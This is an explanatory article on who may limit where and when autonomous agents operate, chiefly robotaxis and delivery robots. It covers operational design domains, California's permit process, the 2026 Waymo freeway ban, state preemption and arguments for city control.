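# Local control over where and when autonomous AI agents may operate

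## What it means to limit where and when an AI agent may act

Local control over autonomous AI agents is the power of a city, state or other public authority to decide where, when and for what work they may operate in its territory. The dispute over that power is furthest along for robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. By July 2026, Waymo ran driverless cars in eleven American cities. Congress had still passed no law on self-driving cars, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), and states and cities were filling the gap with their own rules. The same dispute now arises over software that books, trades, prescribes and advises, though it is much less clear what counts as the place where such software operates.

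### Two agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, either through a machine such as a car or through software. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, uses a similar definition. According to Singapore's framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), there is no agreed definition of an agent, but agents commonly plan with some independence and act over several steps.

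A robotaxi fits any of these definitions. A passenger names a destination, and the car plans the route, steers, brakes and gives way without further instructions.

Some landlords already use simple software agents to help rent out flats. Multi-Housing News' *The 24/7 Leasing Agent* describes agents that answer a renter's questions and book a viewing at two in the morning. Another of its articles, *AI—and Renter Choice—Are Reshaping the Leasing Agent's Job*, reports that at the American landlord Veris Residential, about 60 percent of enquiries and other contacts come outside business hours and go to a virtual assistant named Quinn. Suppose a landlord lets such an agent also screen applicants, propose a rent and chase late payments. It would then do most of what a human letting agent does, but it would not have a location in the way a car does. The flat may be in one city, the applicant in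 another, the landlord in a third, and the computer that runs the software somewhere else.

How much an agent does alone is separate from how much it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as the developer's choice. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. An authority can therefore restrict an agent without changing where it operates, by requiring a person to watch it or approve its actions.

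### What an agent can do and what it may do

Engineers already have a term for the conditions in which a machine works, "operational design domain" (ODD). It comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The first version, issued in 2014, used the phrase "driving mode", which SAE later replaced with ODD because it considered the phrase imprecise. DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, traces SAE's 2018 wording to a definition that the US Department of Transportation offered in 2016. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) still call J3016 the prevalent scheme, though they find it difficult for non-specialists to understand.

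An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's maker has designed it to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists among these conditions the weather, the geography, the time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of its examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. The truck's ODD is the port, the particular roads of that route, and daytime. All these conditions must hold at once, so the truck is outside its ODD if it drives the right road at night.

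Software has an ODD too, even if nobody has written it down. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. In late 2025, the same system did the same task for different customers at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. One shop is weak evidence for anything general, and the models have improved since, but the case shows why a description of where software works has to cover more than the task. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes ODDs for AI systems of every kind and includes the people around the system in the description.

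The permitted domain, unlike the ODD, is the set of places, times and activities in which a public authority allows an agent to act. Consider a car that drives as well at night as by day, in a city that allows driverless cars only in daylight. On a dry, empty street at midnight, the car is inside its ODD but outside its permitted domain. The reverse is true at noon in a snowstorm that the car wasn't designed to handle. The car should run only where the two domains overlap, and the company may narrow that range further for business reasons.

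Different people change the two boundaries. Better sensors might add snow to *D* without changing *P*, while a city council vote might add night to *P* without making any car better at driving in the dark. SAE International makes the same distinction. Its level 5 is for cars with no design limits on where they drive, so a car that can handle every road in the United States still counts as level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada and Mexico.

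Some engineers merge the two. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) puts authorisation inside the ODD, and gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but may not do so at certain hours. This makes sense for a check that runs inside the robot, because the robot needs a single answer, go or stop. But it obscures who decides when the robot may operate, which is a problem when that is in dispute. If the hospital changes its visiting hours, the robot's "design" domain changes without any designer's involvement.

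An authority might allow a machine to do less than it can for two reasons. First, the machine may not perform as its maker intended, and its operational design domain (ODD) records only that intention. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, complained to developers that their cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. He refused to treat such scenes as rare exceptions. Second, a car that never makes a driving error can still cause problems. A bill before the council of Washington, D.C., would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile, to deter empty cars from circling in search of riders.

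### How an authority draws a limit

An authority can draw a permitted domain by place, by time or by activity. For place, the usual tool is a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that a machine or service is set to stay inside or outside. Time needs only a clock and a calendar. Activity is the hardest to draw, because someone has to say where one activity stops and the next begins. Applied to the two agents above, invented limits might look like this:

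| Limit drawn by | Robotaxi | Agent that rents out flats |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Only inside the city centre | Only for flats within the city |
| Time | Only in daylight | No messages to tenants after 9 p.m. |
| Activity | Passengers, but no parcels | May book viewings, but may not reject an applicant |

Real limits mix them. A rule against robotaxis collecting passengers outside schools at closing time uses all three.

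However an authority defines the domain, the limit takes one of four forms. Each form binds the deployer, the company or person that puts the agent to work and is responsible for it.

A ban forbids the operation outright. A New Jersey bill would effectively ban Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras alone, by requiring every self-driving car to carry cameras and at least two additional sensors.

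Under a permit system, such as California's for robotaxis, each deployer needs the authority's approval before it can operate. The deployer has to make its case, and the authority can refuse or grant less than the deployer asked for.

A standing condition allows anyone who meets it to operate. American states that allow delivery robots on pavements typically cap their speed, usually between 4 and 12 miles an hour, and usually require a person to monitor them, on the spot or remotely. Under this kind of rule, the authority mostly checks compliance after operators have started.

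A temporary exclusion closes a place, such as the block around a fire or the route of a parade, for a while and typically at short notice. Morrison complained, in effect, that robotaxis were missing such exclusions, which human drivers recognize from flares, cones and flashing lights.

A rule worded as a standing condition can act as a ban. New Jersey's bill is worded this way, but its effect on one company is a ban. In Minneapolis, the city council passed an ordinance that would require a human monitor in driverless vehicles. This is also a standing condition, but a robotaxi with a paid employee on board has lost much of its commercial purpose, so an operator could fairly call the rule a ban. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. An attempt to override the veto failed 7–5 in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle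 ordinance*. The ordinance's backers intend to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

### Who has the power to draw it

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally set safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and local governments regulate the use of the streets. A robotaxi does not fit this division because the vehicle is also the driver. Rules about equipment and rules about driving competence now apply to the same product, so the federal government and the states can each claim authority to regulate it.

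Cities are in the weakest position, since their powers come from the state. *Local Authority and Emerging Technology*, a report by Bauer, Funk and colleagues for the National League of Cities, describes the two doctrines that govern those powers. Under Dillon's Rule, the state legislature controls what a city may do, and a city often needs the state's express permission to make policy on a subject. Under home rule, which some states began to adopt in the early 1900s, the state grants cities some power in advance and limits its own interference. That power covers only certain fields, and courts regularly have to decide which ones.

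A state can generally take back the powers it gives its cities. Preemption is when a higher level of government removes some or all of a lower level's power to make rules on a subject. A state may set a floor, which cities can add to, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. State laws on delivery robots usually set a ceiling. Bauer and colleagues looked at state law on three technologies (artificial intelligence, delivery robots and facial recognition) and found that 51 percent of states limit local authority over at least one of them, while 37 percent expand it over at least one. Their employer lobbies for cities, and their count of AI laws stops at September 2023. The count also deals largely with how city governments may use the technology, so it measures how readily states step in rather than how many robotaxi laws exist.

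A city's options for restricting self-driving cars depend on what its state has already decided. After a state bill on the cars failed in Minnesota, Minneapolis could at least try to write an ordinance. In San Diego, California's permits already determine whether the cars may operate. KGTV's *San Diego City councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that two council members there set out to urge state and local officials to "restore local control" over what drives on city streets. *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, reports that the council then passed a resolution making that request. The resolution does not itself restrict the cars.

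A territorial authority, such as a city, state or nation, makes rules for many kinds of activity within its boundary. A sector regulator governs a single kind of activity, such as medicine, banking or the letting of homes, throughout its territory. For the agent that rents out flats, the city's housing department would be a territorial authority, while a state board that licenses letting agents would be a sector regulator, with the same rules in every town of the state. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It covers the whole Union, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and that one main way a system enters that class is by being used in one of eight listed areas, including the administration of justice and access to education. Sector specialists have also begun to adopt the engineers' idea of an ODD, and Hsu, Bankhwal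 and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose giving every financial agent its own.

### What the parties disagree about

People disagree partly about who knows enough to set good limits. A good limit depends on facts about the place (which junction floods, when the school lets out), facts about the machine, which its maker knows best, and facts about the trade. Bauer and colleagues argue that municipalities, as the level of government closest to the people, are well placed to see how residents experience a new technology. That may be true for streets, but city officials probably know no more than a state licensing board about how an AI letting agent works.

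Having the expertise to set a limit does not give anyone the right to set it. The council members in San Diego could concede that the state has better engineers and still hold that residents should decide what drives on their streets. But those streets also serve people who cannot vote in the city, such as commuters and visitors. A city's elected officials may also disagree with each other. In Minneapolis, the mayor and most of the voting council members took opposite sides, though they answered to the same city's voters.

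Axios reported that the growing patchwork of rules that differ from one jurisdiction to the next could become the next major hurdle for robotaxi companies in the United States. The league's officers prefer to call cities "laboratories of democracy", places that try things out so that others can learn from them. Both descriptions can be true of the same set of rules, depending on how much difficulty a given difference causes and whether anyone learns from it.

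The cost depends in turn on whether an agent can follow many sets of rules. A human driver who crosses six suburbs in an hour does not read six codes of ordinances, but software could in principle, if the rules exist in a form it can use and it can determine which ones apply. Determining which rules apply is easier for a car with satellite positioning than for a program that lets a flat in one state to an applicant in another. If agents can do all this cheaply, much of the argument from cost no longer holds, and the remaining expense is that of the people who must write, contest and enforce the rules.

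## How operating areas are set for robotaxis and delivery robots

A robotaxi company proposes its own operating area, which public authorities then accept, refuse or shrink. Countries differ widely in which authorities decide and whether cities are among them. In California, two state agencies decide, and cities mostly learn of their decisions by mail.

### One expansion in California

Until late 2025, Waymo's operating area in Southern California lay mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News. On 21 November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego. Waymo could not sell driverless rides in the new territory until the California Public Utilities Commission also gave its approval on 14 August 2026. The Commission's letter to Waymo, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004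 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), explains how the two agencies divide the work.

The company moves first, by defining its ODD. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules in force since April 2026, a manufacturer names the domain and lists the weather, road types and other conditions its cars cannot handle reliably. It also certifies that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves anywhere else. To enlarge the domain, a maker of ordinary cars must first drive 25,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended area. It must also update its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The application costs $3,275. (Waymo's 2025 enlargement went through under an earlier version of these rules.)

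The DMV then decides whether the cars may use those roads. According to Huneycutt, it issues the permit if the company has supplied everything required and the DMV is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The DMV considers only safety, not whether residents want the service or whether the streets have room for it. Californian officials still call the approved area an ODD, although the DMV's approval turns the company's design into a permitted domain.

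The Commission comes last because it regulates paid passenger transport. It asks for a Passenger Safety Plan and does not re-examine the driving. The plan describes how riders will find the right car, reach a person during the trip and get help if someone hostile approaches, and how all of this will work for passengers with disabilities. The Commission itself approves a company's first driverless service. Later changes go to its staff, who need only make a technical check that the request fits what the Commission has already authorised. Staff therefore opened San Diego to paid driverless rides through a decision about a safety plan.

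Waymo filed its revised plan on 28 January 2026. On 1 May the staff asked for more detail on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders when the service breaks down. Waymo answered two weeks later. Commission approval came almost nine months after DMV approval, compared with about seven weeks for the 2024 expansion into Los Angeles and about nine weeks for the 2025 expansion around San José. Waymo caused some of the delay by waiting more than two months to file.

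### Where a city may comment, and who must listen

At the DMV stage, the company must certify that it has told local authorities in writing what the cars' operational design domain (ODD) is, which public roads in their jurisdiction the cars will use, on which days and at what times, and from what date. It must also give them a contact. The notice provision does not require the company or the DMV to wait for a reply. It also does not require the company to say how many cars it will operate, although the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* does require that number for driverless tests.

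At the Commission stage, anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, such as a legal violation or a material error in the company's data. Protesters cannot object on policy grounds if the company's request follows rules the Commission has already made.

Waymo's plan drew two protests, one from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, and one from its taxicab committee. MTS feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and argued that the service would hurt the taxi trade. It also objected that local governments had no authority over where the cars operate, and said they should have a say in whether the service came to their communities at all. Waymo replied that the Commission had already considered and rejected a municipal veto because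 it would create a patchwork.

The staff agreed that these were not proper grounds. Huneycutt wrote that competition with taxis and local control were broader policy matters that belonged in the Commission's open rulemaking on autonomous vehicles, and that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. MTS may still have had some influence, since the staff's questions in May covered breakdowns of the kind it had described, but the letter does not connect the two. San Diego's regional chamber of commerce, unlike MTS, was among the 29 organisations and individuals who wrote in support, as were Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for blind people.

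Cities, like anyone else, could comment on the California DMV's new regulations while the agency was writing them. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026. California law requires an agency to respond to such comments, but not to adopt them. A city therefore has its best chance to influence robotaxi rules before any company has announced plans to operate there, when its officials have the least reason to pay attention.

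San Diego's council voted unanimously for its resolution on local control a month after the Commission's approval, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials renewed the demand for local control in November after an incident at a trolley station. The state is not obliged to act on either the resolution or the officials' demand.

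Cities keep their ordinary traffic powers. A manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to obey local driving ordinances, and must update the cars by the date a new ordinance takes effect. If a city bans left turns at a junction, the ban applies to robotaxis too, and a police officer can send the company a notice when one of its cars violates it. Local emergency officials can also order the cars out of an area for the length of an incident. But a city cannot bar driverless cars from a street that stays open to other traffic.

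### The power to shrink an area

In April 2026 the California DMV gained more precise control over companies that already hold a permit. When public safety requires it, the DMV can now restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

A regulator whose main sanction is to take away a permit must either end a service or tolerate its faults. California ended the service of the robotaxi company Cruise, which lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California State Assembly paper. The new power lets the DMV stop only the part of an operation that has gone wrong, for instance by keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain.

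Three of the four limits (location, speed and weather) could also appear in an ODD. Fleet size is different because an ODD describes what one car can handle. A car that copes well alone may still cause trouble in a fleet of two thousand if the cars all stop at once or converge on the same street. But the DMV may cap a fleet only for safety reasons, so a mayor who wants fewer robotaxis because they compete with buses would have to find a safety argument and persuade the DMV of it.

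### The freeway order of November 2026

The DMV used this kind of power within seven months, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California on 11 November 2026. The public learned of the order six days later. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes together. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the car to force it to slow down.

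The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Waymo stressed that there had been no injuries or collisions on Route 101. That bears on how serious the incidents were, but it does not rebut the DMV's claim, because the definition concerns the likelihood of future injury, and there were construction workers inside the closures.

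The better evidence for the order is that an earlier repair had failed. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the company had paused freeway rides in four cities while it worked on the problem. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such cases. It resumed freeway rides in late July with updated software, but by early November its cars had entered a closure again. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited those earlier restrictions and corrections when he explained the decision to KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo has claimed that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence about this fault, because it averages over all the company's driverless miles and very few of those pass through a freeway work zone.

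California's order bars Waymo from freeways for paid service and driverless testing, although freeways are still within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which Waymo designed its cars to drive. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that rides on surface streets continue, as does freeway testing with a trained specialist in the car. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The DMV will judge the evidence and has not set a date.

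Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in the last three. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. A fault in shared software is likely to affect every city, so one state regulator's finding can change Waymo's operations in Texas. But that effect lasts only as long as Waymo chooses, since it could resume freeway rides in places like Phoenix without California's permission.

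The pause was still in place on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, and no news of an end to California's order had appeared by early December. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer and run entirely on city streets, so a state order made for good safety reasons has probably put more robotaxi miles on the roads where cities have been asking for control.

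### The bill that would have given cities a permit

California's legislature has considered giving cities what San Diego is asking for. In 2024 state senator Dave Cortese of San José introduced SB 915, which would have let a city or county pass its own ordinance on driverless services that the state had already approved. The ordinance could have required a local permit in addition to the state's approval, capped the number of vehicles, restricted their hours and charged the operator fees. The DMV and the Commission would have kept their roles.

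The Senate passed the bill in May 2024. That summer Cortese pulled it before the Assembly's transportation committee could vote, and it died there. A narrower bill from the same session, AB 1777, became law. It created the notices that police can now send to companies and the emergency orders that clear cars from an area. Cities therefore gained some power over how robotaxis behave on their streets on a given day, but no power over whether robotaxis could operate there.

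### Texas, where the law bars city rules

In 2017, Texas passed SB 2205 (now section 545.452 of the Transportation Code, in relevant part), which barred cities, counties and other political subdivisions from imposing a franchise or any other regulation related to the operation of automated vehicles. At first, a company could run a driverless car on any road in the state without getting its operating area approved, as long as the car was insured and registered, met federal standards, could obey traffic laws and carried a recording device.

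A second act, SB 2807 of 2025, requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. Applicants must make formal statements about their vehicles and give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The act brought state regulation in Texas somewhat closer to California's, but left the bar on city rules in place.

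In Austin, for example, Waymo decided to take its robotaxis off the freeways in November 2026, after an order from another state. The city council could not have required the company to leave the freeways or to stay on them.

### Britain, Germany and Japan

Great Britain gives local bodies a veto over self-driving passenger services that resemble taxis and, in some areas, over those that resemble buses. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company needs national authorisation of its vehicle as self-driving. If it wants relief from the old taxi and bus laws, it also needs a national permit for the passenger service, which specifies the area. Under section 85, if the service resembles a taxi or private hire car, the national authority cannot grant the permit without consent from each licensing authority in that area. This is normally the council that licenses taxis, but in London, where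 Waymo has been preparing a service, it is Transport for London. Section 86 requires consent for a service that resembles a bus where a public body franchises the local buses. That body, which sets the routes and contracts companies to run them, must give the consent. The national authority must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect.

A taxi licensing authority knows the trade and its passengers well, but it also deals every week with drivers whose living a robotaxi threatens, and it may give their objections more weight than the interests of future riders. The local authority can veto the grant of a permit, but if the cars cause problems later, it has to ask the national authority to vary, suspend or withdraw the permit.

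Germany approves the vehicle and its operating area separately. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires an operating permit for the vehicle, which the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues. Section 1e also requires the vehicle to run in a "defined operating area". For most roads, an authority designated by state law approves that area. This division follows the difference between an ODD and a permitted domain more closely than California's procedure does. The act does not require a municipality's consent. But Hamburg, where the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA has been testing driverless minibuses, is both a city and a federal state, so its government has a power to approve operating areas that Munich's could get only from Bavaria.

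In Japan, operators of driverless services have had to apply for permission from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, since an amended Road Traffic Act took effect in April 2023. One condition for permission is that the service should improve the convenience or welfare of local residents. Before deciding, the commission must hear from the mayor of each municipality on the route about that condition, though the mayor's opinion is not binding. California's DMV, by contrast, is not required to consider whether a service benefits local residents.

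The first such permission went to Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, in 2023. A company that the town helped set up runs small carts there, which carry passengers along a former railway line at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Hearing the mayor is a formality when the town helped create the operator. The hearing would matter more if a large outside company wanted to run several hundred cars, but the Eiheiji case doesn't show how a commission would then treat a mayor who objected.

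| | Who proposes the area | Who decides | Whom they must inform or consult | Who can stop a running service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | The DMV for the roads; the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | The company notifies local authorities; anyone may protest to the Commission on limited grounds | The DMV; the Commission for paid rides |
| Texas | The company, with no separate approval of the area | The state DMV authorises the operator | No city has a formal role | The state DMV |
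| Great Britain (taxi-like services) | The company | The national authority, with the consent of the local licensing authority | Affected traffic authorities and emergency services | The national authority |
| Germany | The vehicle's operator | For most roads, an authority named by the federal state | The act leaves this to regulations and state practice | The approving authority for the area; the federal authority for the vehicle |
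| Japan | The operator | The prefecture's public safety commission | The mayor of each municipality on the route, among others | The public safety commission |

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Unlike robotaxis, most delivery robots travel on the pavement. They are about the size of a picnic cooler and carry meals or parcels at roughly walking pace. City governments already limit use of the pavement by requiring permits for café tables, building work and market stalls, and robots take room from people on foot and in wheelchairs. Some cities therefore required permits for the robots too.

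San Francisco's 2017 ordinance on delivery robots is among the strictest, and offers permits only for testing. Each company may run up to three robots, with no more than nine in the whole city at a time. The robots must stay in certain industrial districts with wide enough pavements, travel at no more than three miles an hour and have a human operator within 30 feet. The ordinance is nearly a ban, because it allows each company so few robots and requires an attendant for each. It is also a permitted domain in the full sense, since the city limits place, number, speed and supervision.

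Many states have since limited how strictly cities can regulate delivery robots. A 2019 Texas law allows the robots on sidewalks statewide at up to 10 miles an hour, and lets cities regulate them only in ways that don't conflict with state rules. A Texas city could probably require some precautions around a crowded market square, but it could hardly copy San Francisco's cap of nine robots, since that would prevent what the state has expressly allowed.

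Texas cities have more say over delivery robots that travel at 10 miles an hour than over robotaxis that travel at 60. Robotaxis are plainly more dangerous, so risk cannot explain the difference. More likely, the legislature regarded sidewalks as a local concern and roads as a network, on which a car should be able to cross a city boundary without meeting new rules.

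## The case for letting cities decide

City officials who want more control over robotaxis think roads are as local as pavements. A stalled car blocks one street, and the people stuck behind it often complain to the city. "Local control" now refers to two quite different demands. One is for a veto over whether robotaxis may operate in a city at all. The other is for smaller powers over how they operate, such as seeing data, setting hours or managing the kerb.

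### What cities ask for

In January 2026, the board of San Diego's transit agency, MTS, voted almost unanimously to oppose driverless services that lacked local regulation or oversight, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The board urged the state to restore "the right of communities to vote on whether autonomous vehicles may operate", as Times of San Diego (2026) reported, and sought to keep the cars from serving the airport.

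The San Diego City Council's resolution of September 2026 also urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego. Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, describes a request for local control over the deployment of artificial intelligence as well as cars. But the resolution was to back H.R. 10033, a bill in Congress that would set federal requirements for how robotaxi companies coordinate with emergency services, according to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026). Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, noted that driverless taxis had been in the news for getting in the way of first responders. The council was apparently content with a national rule on that problem.

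Officials in Los Angeles have pursued both demands. In September 2025 the head of the city's transport department recommended in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025) that the council support bills that put local control first "in the decision to deploy" the cars. That December, a council committee endorsed the idea. A resolution proposed the following April (Los Angeles City Council, 2026) supports a state bill, SB 1246, with more modest aims. The bill would require companies to publish monthly figures on stoppages, obstructions and response times, and to pay the local jurisdiction up to $10,000 for each car that obstructed an emergency operation.

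The fullest list of smaller requests comes from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), whose members include transport agencies in the United States and Canada. Staff from 22 cities contributed to NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide for cities that expect the cars or already have them. It advises cities to ask every company for five things:

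- a map of the service area
- the number of cars on city streets
- the miles driven with passengers and without them
- information about incidents
- where trips begin and end

NACTO also wants fees that cover what the cars cost a city, control over where they pick up and drop off passengers, and digital "stay-away zones" around emergencies. It suggests that cities and companies plan together for large events, nightlife and the lower speed limits near schools at certain hours. It favours city permit programmes, and a city that issues permits can usually refuse them, though NACTO does not ask for a veto outright.

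Cities can do some of this without any new power. Robotaxi companies need land for charging depots, and cities control land use even where the state has preempted their power over the cars. NACTO suggests that cities use depot approvals as leverage to get data.

### Local knowledge

The argument from local knowledge draws on Hayek's (1945) essay on economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued that who should decide how a society uses its resources depends on who has the relevant knowledge. A body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but many decisions depend on "the particular circumstances of time and place", which are scattered among many people and soon out of date. One of Hayek's examples is the estate agent, who knows almost nothing except which opportunities are open at the moment. Such knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics,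 because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the authority must leave some decisions to the "man on the spot".

For robotaxis, the argument has two premises. The first is that the right limit for a street often depends on local facts, such as a burst water main, a Sunday market or the minute when a school lets out. The second is that city staff learn these facts sooner than a state agency does. This is especially plausible when the city creates the fact itself, by granting the permit that closes the road for a parade.

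If both premises hold, cities should be able to set hours and temporary exclusions, but it doesn't follow that they should have a veto. Whether a car can detect a cyclist in heavy rain is closer to the scientific knowledge that Hayek left to experts, and the answer is much the same in San Diego as in Sacramento.

Hayek's essay can also be used against a city council. It is about individuals, who learn what they need to know about the wider world mainly from prices. A council that makes one rule for a million residents is a central planner on a small scale. It may even know less about a junction than the company whose cars pass through it all day. NACTO concedes that city staff rarely have the data to understand how robotaxis affect their streets. Where companies share nothing, it suggests that cities collect complaints from their telephone service lines and council offices, and count robotaxis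 in existing video footage. Cities therefore ask companies for data on how the fleets operate, to add to what they already know about their streets.

An incident in San Diego shows how hard it is to tell what local knowledge contributes. MTS had warned the state that stalled robotaxis would block its trolley tracks. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped on the tracks near a downtown station, then reversed through the lowered crossing gate as a train approached, according to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry. The car damaged the gate, but there is no report that the train hit the car. Murga reported that local transport officials cited the incident when they renewed their demand for control.

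MTS was right about the risk, but it based its warning on a power cut in San Francisco rather than on special knowledge of its own crossings. It is also unclear what a city with more authority would have done about this crossing, other than keep the cars away from it.

### Answering for failures

When a robotaxi stops in a bus lane, residents call the city, which sends someone to move it. NACTO warns that robotaxis will "inevitably" block emergency crews and public transport. It also expects cities to have trouble towing cars that have shut down. Most cities pay for this work from their general funds and take staff off other projects to do it.

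The accountability argument combines these facts with the principle that officials should have the power to prevent the problems voters blame them for. Otherwise elections do not work as they should. A council member who cannot restrict robotaxis may lose their seat over them, while the head of the state agency that approved them never appears on the city's ballot. Sean Elo-Rivera, the council member behind much of San Diego's campaign, told ABC 10 News San Diego that a community "should have some say" over technologies that affect its members' lives.

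The state could also correct the mismatch by making companies pay for the trouble they cause, as SB 1246 would. NACTO recommends that cities calculate their full costs, including the hours firefighters spend on training and incidents, and set fees to match. Once companies pay these costs, the case for local control rests on harms that money can't repair, such as an ambulance that arrives too late. That case is narrower but still serious, and it may explain why, as NACTO observes, police and fire chiefs often argue for local regulation more persuasively than transport officials do.

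This kind of accountability also favours caution. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, people call to complain the same day, but a resident who would have used a service the city turned away may never think to complain. A council that responds to complaints will therefore hear more about the harm robotaxis do than about the good they might have done.

### Towns that want different things

Even if a state agency knew every town's conditions in detail and answered every call, a single statewide rule might suit some towns badly. A beach town with many late-night bars may want robotaxis at two in the morning, while a suburb whose residents sleep next to the charging depot may not, and neither is mistaken about the facts. If the effects fall mainly on the people who live there, each town can have the rule it prefers without much harm to the other, whereas a single rule will disappoint at least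 one of them.

In San Diego, this argument is largely about jobs. Elo-Rivera and a fellow council member, Marni von Wilpert, pointed out that thousands of San Diegans earn their living as taxi, rideshare and delivery drivers. A city might reasonably prefer slower change over cheaper rides, but the DMV cannot weigh that preference because it considers only safety.

The argument that local rules should fit what residents want supports a veto better than the other arguments for local control do. Under that argument, a city can refuse robotaxis simply because its residents don't want them. If the city instead appeals to its knowledge of its streets, it has to show that this knowledge bears on the rule it wants.

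However, a city's residents rarely all want the same thing. San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), sent to the mayor, the council and MTS in March, urged the city to take an active regulatory role so that Waymo would not worsen the transport inequities that disabled and older people already face. Several groups for blind people, by contrast, wrote to the state in support of Waymo's expansion. A veto would satisfy neither side very well, but a permit that required enough wheelchair-accessible cars might satisfy both. Even the argument that local rules suit local needs therefore often supports powers over how the cars operate, rather than a veto.

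### Cities as laboratories

Nobody yet knows the best way to regulate robotaxis. Supporters of local control argue that many cities trying different rules will find out faster than one state trying a single rule. If California changed its rule everywhere on the same day, it would have no similar city still under the old rule to compare with.

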